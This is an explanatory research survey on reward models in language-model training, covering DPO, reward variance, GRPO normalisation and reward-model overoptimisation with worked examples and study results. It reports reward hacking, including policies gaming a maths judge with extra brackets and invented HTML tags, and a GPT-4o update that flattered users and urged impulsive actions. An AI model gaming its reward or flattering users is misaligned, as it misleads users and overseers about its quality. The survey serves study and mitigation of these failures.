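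According to Lambert, DPO commonly lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response, the rejected one by more, and the practical effect of this is not well understood. It can be harmless if the preferred response is mediocre, because a good policy should write something better. The risk is that the loss does not control which responses gain the lost probability. Lambert mentions the effect as one possible reason why methods that keep sampling new responses can do better.

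Researchers have proposed several fixes. Cal-DPO adjusts the optimisation, and AlphaPO changes the shape of the implicit reward. Other losses depend on the preferred response's own probability as well as on the gap. For example, adding the negative log-probability of that response to the loss would distinguish the two policies in the table, because this term is 1.43 for Policy 1 and 2.81 for Policy 2. Another approach samples new responses during training, so that the comparisons include what the policy has begun to write.

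### Bias, variance, memory and fresh samples

| Method | Bias | Variance | Memory | New responses during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None for the expected reward, before clipping | High | No backward pass through the reward model | Yes |
| DRaFT through all steps | None for the expected reward | Low at each step, but gradients can explode | Activations of every denoising step, unless recomputed | Yes |
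| DRaFT or AlignProp, truncated | Omits the earlier steps | Lower | Activations of the last K steps | Yes |
| Soft or straight-through tokens | Depends on how the reward varies between tokens | Usually low, but rises at low temperatures | Backward pass through the reward model and the generated text | Yes |
| DPO | None for its own loss, which covers only the recorded pairs | Only from the choice of pairs | Policy and reference model | No |

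A noisy gradient can be better than a low-variance one if it is unbiased. Averaging more samples reduces variance but not bias, so in the three-response example the policy gradient approaches the right answer, while the soft-token gradient still points in the wrong direction. But sampling takes a lot of compute, and *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes that biased estimators often yield useful gradients. Even for images, the unbiased version is not always practical. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes the memory requirements of full DRaFT as prohibitive at scale.

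DPO saves the most computation. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that policy-gradient methods have to generate text before each update, whereas DPO needs only the log-probabilities of existing texts. An engineer can also run the reference model over the whole dataset beforehand and store the results, which Lambert says halves peak memory.

The drawback is that DPO learns from responses that other models, or earlier versions of the policy, may have written. Online DPO instead samples pairs from the current policy, and a variant called D2PO uses a reward model to label new pairs during training. Both methods bring back much of the complexity that DPO removed.

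It is not clear how much the source of the responses matters. The Tülu 3 team found that some of the responses should come from the model being trained. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 followed a different theory, Delta Learning, in which the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than their source. Both took their preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

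## Why an accurate reward model can still teach slowly

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks as people do. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same score to the responses the policy is likely to generate, the gradient is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

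### Accuracy and reward variance

Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the policy's likely responses. For one prompt it is

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r])²] = ½E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. The second form is half the average squared difference between their scores.

Take the three equally likely responses A, B and C again, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table compares three reward models by what one exact policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 does to the expected true reward, which starts at 0.5:

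| Scores for A, B and C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Gradient for the three logits | True reward after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.167 | +0.167, 0, −0.167 | 0.555 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.000067 | +0.0033, 0, −0.0033 | 0.501 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.167 | +0.167, −0.167, 0 | 0.530 |

The first two models rank the responses identically, but the second gives a gradient fifty times smaller. The third puts B and C in the wrong order, yet the first step using it raises the true reward more than 25 times as much as the first step using the second model.

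Reward variance is different from the variance of a gradient estimate, which measures the noise from sampling. Without a baseline, adding 10 to every score makes a single-sample gradient estimate far noisier but leaves the reward variance at 0.167. Engineers want low-variance gradient estimates, but a reward variance near zero leaves the policy with almost nothing to learn from.

In this example, multiplying the scores by 50 would solve the problem. In real training, the gradient comes from a few sampled responses, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the sampling noise. And a single factor cannot help if the scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others.

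### Why low variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low reward variance slows training for language models in general. The first step is to show that the gradient is small. Since a baseline does not change the exact gradient, one can write it for a single prompt as

∇J = E[(r(y) − E[r]) ∇log π(y)]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

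‖∇J‖ ≤ √Var(r) × √E[‖∇log π(y)‖²]

The gradient can therefore be no larger than the standard deviation of the rewards times a factor that depends only on the policy.

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. That happens near the saddle point of the two-weight network, where the gradient starts close to zero and grows by about 10% per step. Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. The time t needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount then satisfies

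t ≥ c/(8L²G²V^(1/3))

Here V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, and L is the maximum response length. G is the largest possible ratio of the change in the network's logits to a small change in its parameters. c lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the required increase and the strength of the KL penalty. The same limit applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward.

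A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises the minimum time tenfold. The actual slowdown can be worse. For a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for each response, the proof gives a higher minimum that is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. The second reward model in the table has 2,500 times less variance than the first, so the general minimum rises about 14-fold and the tabular minimum 50-fold.

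The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The general limit is very loose, since L² alone is 262,144 for 512-token responses. It describes how training time scales but cannot predict how long a run will take. In principle, G could also grow during training and offset the low variance.

For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues proved two further results. The first is that for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some very inaccurate one makes it fast. The fast model gives one good response a high score and puts nearly all other pairs of responses in the wrong order, like the third model in the table. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%. Fast and slow reward models both exist at almost any level of accuracy, so the result does not make accuracy a disadvantage. If engineers use a reward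 model only to pick the best of several responses, just the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

The second result is that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to one excellent response and −1 to everything else. For a policy that writes that response 20% of the time, the reward variance is 0.64. For a policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is 0.0004. A reward model that favours a different excellent response could have high variance for the second policy and low variance for the first.

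### A perfectly accurate model that lost

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, stood in for human judgement and supplied the "true" reward. The researchers then trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs were written by the policy from 0% to 100%. The remaining prompts used UltraFeedback's own pairs.

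They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the true reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This model still ranked every pair correctly. For comparison, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
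| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first rescaled each model's scores to have the same overall spread across prompts and responses. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of that spread that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For the true reward, about three-quarters of the spread came from differences between prompts, which cannot help the policy learn which response to prefer.

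Training used RLOO with two responses per prompt, and the researchers repeated each run three times. The true reward rose much more slowly with the accurate, low-variance model than with less accurate ones. During roughly the first full pass through the prompts, some learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself did. That lead did not last, because the true reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward model and could later fall. Accurate models, however, reached a given true reward while moving the policy less far from the reference model.

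After half a pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had correlations of −0.76 and −0.28 with the same two increases. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the increase in the true reward, at 0.94.

These correlations need some caution. They come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to be both accurate and slow, which helps explain the negative values for accuracy. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. The 0.98 is also partly a matter of units, since a model that spreads its scores more widely will show a larger increase for the same change in the policy. Variance predicted the true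 reward less well in the other experiments:

| Experiment | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | Variance plus accuracy, and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised training on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the last experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so the experiment could show little about the effect of variance. The evidence that very low variance is harmful is stronger than the evidence that more variance is always better.

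### The best reward model depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows the increase in true reward for three of the policies, alongside each reward model's score on the RewardBench test:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, supervised | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
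| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model performed best for each policy, although the lead on Pythia-1B was within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies and produced the largest increases in its own score. But it ranked only 64–68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, and as a result, much of that increase did not carry over to the true reward.

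The same reward model can also have very different variances on related policies. For GRM-Gemma-2-2B, the variance was 0.50 on the supervised Llama model and 0.26 on the Instruct version, which had been through more post-training. However, the best reward model did not always change with the policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first on all three of the policies tested with about 3 billion parameters, though its lead on one was too small to be meaningful.

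### Does GRPO remove the problem?

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which might seem to make reward variance irrelevant. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that GRPO can work well with an imperfect reward model as long as the model preserves the ranking. This holds in the three-response example, where scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same advantages (1.22, 0 and −1.22) as scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

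The division would also largely cancel the shrinkage that Razin and colleagues used to make their accurate low-variance model. They ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, so their experiments do not show that this model would teach slowly with GRPO.

But variance can also be low because good responses are rare, and GRPO only partly corrects for this. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and let Δ be the average ∇log π of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. Without GRPO's division by σ, the group's average update is σ²Δ. With the division, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, the update is σΔ, which still shrinks as correct answers become rarer. If no answer in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero, and rescaling them has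 no effect. In a GRPO run on math problems with eight answers per group, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found groups with no variance in 59% of training steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late.

Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so their main difficulty is noise. Suppose each score contains an error, unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If three responses have true scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, quality accounts for about 98% of the variance in the scores they receive. If their true scores are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, quality accounts for less than 3%. GRPO scales both sets of scores to the same spread, so in the second case it makes a full-sized update that consists mostly of noise.

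*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On math problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards, the division made little difference.

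Dividing by the standard deviation also has theoretical support. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that, with 0-or-1 rewards, the curvature of the objective for a prompt is at most a constant times its reward variance. Training can therefore take larger steps on low-variance prompts without overshooting, and the division makes those steps larger. They prove a better convergence guarantee for GRPO than for plain REINFORCE when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. The proof assumes that gradients are exact, that each question has a single correct answer, and that gradients from different questions do not interfere. In their experiments on math problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. These results do not conflict with the evidence that the division amplifies noise,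 because exact gradients contain no sampling noise and rewards from checked answers contain no reward model error.

Other parts of the loss matter too. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients from each. The gradient from the reward grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed the same, so these extra terms dominated the update on low-variance prompts. The paper links this to a failure in which a model's reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the question. As a remedy, the researchers trained only on the prompts with the highest reward variance in each batch, which improved results on planning, math, web navigation and coding tasks.

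Another approach, from *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the rewards in each group to make their variance as large as possible without changing their average or reversing the order of any two responses. For four equally likely responses with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO's advantages change from 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Yang and colleagues report faster training than with ordinary GRPO. Since GRPO cancels any change of scale, the gain must come from the scores' new relative spacing. However, the adjustment can create ties. In this example, the policy no longer learns that the first response is better than the second.

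GRPO therefore solves the problem of scale when the scores are reliable, but it cannot create a signal when the policy almost never writes a good response, and it can make training worse when the score differences are mostly error.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

In April 2026, a group that included Razin went beyond variance and asked how individual scoring errors affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort the errors by their effect on the true reward:

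| Error in the reward model | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| High score for a bad response | Harmful: the policy may learn to write it |
| Middling score for a bad response that the policy often writes | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the response is one of the best |
| Wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes | Harmless |
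| Low score for a mediocre response that is more common than the best one | Helpful: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

Under the policy gradient, the logit of a response in a tabular policy grows at the rate π(y)(r(y) − E[r]), which is its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. The best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre response gains most of the probability, and the best one becomes even rarer. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best response has an advantage of only about 0.2 and recovers very slowly.

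If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, only the best response has a positive advantage, and the policy moves directly towards it. This error lowers the reward variance from 0.54 to 0.04, yet the policy reaches the best response much sooner. High variance makes the reward rise quickly at first, but the policy may be moving towards a mediocre response.

Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and responses that do not influence one another's logits. In a real network, similar responses share parameters. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it may not hinder learning the best one, but if their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best response.

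The researchers used these categories to design harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrongly ranked pair if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so the measure is not a reliable way to choose a reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test, was much less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts.

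A second experiment tested whether to reward partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the requirements were about equally difficult, both rewards tended to work well.

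In some exceptions, the model learned both requirements quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. If the model almost never meets both requirements at the start, an all-or-nothing reward has almost no variance. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

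## When raising the reward score stops improving the responses

A reward model only estimates what people prefer. Overoptimisation happens when training or selection keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality of the responses falls, as judged by a more reliable measure such as fresh human judgements. Researchers also call this reward hacking, a broader term for exploiting any flawed reward.

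### How selection finds the errors

Engineers fit a reward model to comparisons between a limited set of responses, so its scores are most reliable for responses like those. Training the policy to score higher often moves it towards kinds of response that the comparisons did not cover. As the scores rise, more of the highest-scoring responses get their scores because the reward model overrates them.

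Overrated responses can take over even if the policy never changes. In best-of-n selection, a program samples n responses from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of the responses are good and score 2, 89% are bad and score 0, and the remaining 1% are bad but score 3 by mistake. The reward model ranks a good response above a randomly chosen bad one 99% of the time, but the results still deteriorate when n is large:

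| n | Returns a good response | Returns an overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 59% | 10% |
| 23 | 73% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

The average score rises all the way down the table, so it gives no warning that quality peaks at about n = 23.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each proxy using PPO or best-of-n and tracked the gold score.

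To measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy, they used the KL divergence. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The fitted curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β, which is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, describes the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. If the gold score peaked at n = 19, where the KL is about 2, choosing from 8,100 responses, where the KL is about 8, would be no better than taking the first one. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak.

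Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. Surprisingly, a 6-billion-parameter policy did not overoptimise sooner than one with 1.2 billion parameters. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, but two sizes are too few to predict the behaviour of much larger policies.

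Random errors in the score would reduce the improvement but would not make the responses worse. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average, but selecting for higher scores still improves quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model would keep giving longer answers higher scores beyond the point where length helps.

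### What later experiments added

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall in response quality with openly available models. It also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Such noise can make the decline start much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with the same noise level in which sampling more than 16 responses per prompt made results worse.

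The same pattern appears in methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

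The theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. In this model, the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The experiments support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), while √M fitted much worse (0.803).

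### Why pairwise accuracy cannot predict the decline

For questions with right and wrong answers, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

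μ + σ√(2 log n)

The mean matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. Suppose correct responses have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5:

| n | Approximate highest correct score | Approximate highest wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

This reward model ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one 80% of the time, but the chance that best-of-n returns a correct response approaches zero as n grows. Going from one sample to two helps whenever that pairwise accuracy is above 50%. At large n, the result depends on the highest scores, which rarely appear in ordinary accuracy tests.

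The two maxima are about equal at

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This is a rough guide to where the wrong responses catch up, not the exact n with the best accuracy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines a "hacking threshold" by the n at which the expected true reward stops rising. Calculating it requires knowing how true reward varies with the proxy's score.

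### What gradients add

Best-of-n sampling overoptimises the reward score even though it uses no policy gradient and leaves the parameters unchanged. The cause it shares with reinforcement learning is therefore selection by an imperfect score, not backpropagation. Gradients do affect how far the selection can go and which of the score's errors it reaches first.

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the original policy. If the policy writes a response once in a billion attempts, best-of-n with n = 10,000 produces it at most once in 100,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update changes the policy that generates the next samples. An update that favours one overrated response can also make similar ones more likely, because the policy uses the same parameters to generate them all.

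The policy gradient also weights each response by its probability. In the first example, suppose each group is one response with its own logit. The average score is 0.23, so the good response's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.77 = 0.177, compared with 0.01 × 2.77 = 0.028 for the overrated one, and the policy learns the good response first. Once it produces that response almost every time, the average score is close to 2. The good response then has almost no advantage, but the overrated one has an advantage of about 1 and slowly replaces it.

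Shang and colleagues proved that errors on very improbable responses are harmless. This gives little reassurance about long training runs, because the proof only covers responses below a certain probability, and that limit shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation across methods, and these results do not show that policy gradients are inherently more harmful than selection.

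### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

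The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Offline evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user signals. The trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the reward, so they were not an independent check on it.

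OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes, which included memory and fresher data. Unlike the gold-model experiments, the case also involves a problem with the ratings themselves. A reward model could predict users' ratings perfectly and still encourage sycophancy if people give high ratings to answers that do not serve them well.

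### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits overoptimisation by limiting optimisation as a whole. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy reweights the original probabilities by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. In the first example, this gives:

| β | Good responses | Overrated responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 84% |

A strong KL penalty keeps overrated responses from becoming common, but it also keeps good ones from becoming more common. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given KL was the same whatever the strength of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimisation with a KL penalty alone, but only with one so strong that it substantially lowered the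 final gold score.

Stopping early requires a measure of quality other than the reward score. For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no correctness labels. They fit two normal distributions to the reward scores, assume that the one with the higher mean represents correct responses, and use both to estimate n*. The rule could mislead if wrong responses score higher on average.

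### Ensembles and corrected scores

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, while taking the lowest score means that a response must satisfy every model. A third method subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance

For example, scores of 3, 3 and 0 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. With λ = 0.5, the combined score is 1.

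Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Using best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, they saw no overoptimisation when they scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Using the average alone still led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong.

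Ensembles cannot detect an error that all their members share, and shared errors are likely when the members have the same pretrained base and training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites work in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Running several models also takes more computation than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation by attaching three scoring heads to one network, and reports gold scores similar to those of a full ensemble.

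In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) instead correct the scores of a single reward model. They train a small extra network f(e, r) to estimate how plausible a score r is for a response with representation e. To score a new response, their method usually starts from the original score and adjusts r by up to 50 gradient steps that increase f. These steps change only the score, not the parameters of either network.

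This delayed reward hacking under PPO, but every method Lochab and Zhang tested eventually showed it. Their cautious ensembles also did worse than simple averaging, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Lochab and Zhang used three reward models instead of five and a weaker disagreement penalty. The results show that an ensemble's benefit depends on how engineers set it up.

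### Fresh comparisons

Another remedy is to collect comparisons between the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data covers what the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing a run of total distance d into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, where β is the decline coefficient in their formula. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

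In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold reward model in place of people. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than training it only on those from the latest round.

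The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from the original supervised model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, even with a new reward model. Restarting avoids this, but it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

### Penalising large gradients

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. If two similar responses have very different scores but similar true quality, at least one score must be wrong. The researchers therefore look for flat regions, where small changes to the policy do not greatly change its expected reward J. They maximise

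J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, but a program can estimate it by computing ∇J again at slightly shifted parameters and comparing the two results. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 against learned reward models and tuned each method separately. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano, which also supplied the training preferences, preferred the policy's responses to reference answers:

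| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Reference resets periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. In a separate summarisation experiment, the reward levelled off between resets, and the gradient shrank when training continued past that point. The reward model's loss on the policy's new responses fell at the same time, which supports the link between flatness and accuracy.

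The difference was larger when a language model judged answers to school maths problems. Without regularisation, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as this began. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9% without regularisation, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

The mathematical argument assumes continuous outputs and a normally distributed policy, so the support for using the method on text comes from these experiments. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a flat region can still have wrong scores, in which case the penalty could encourage reward hacking. Low reward variance also makes the gradient small, so a small gradient doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate.
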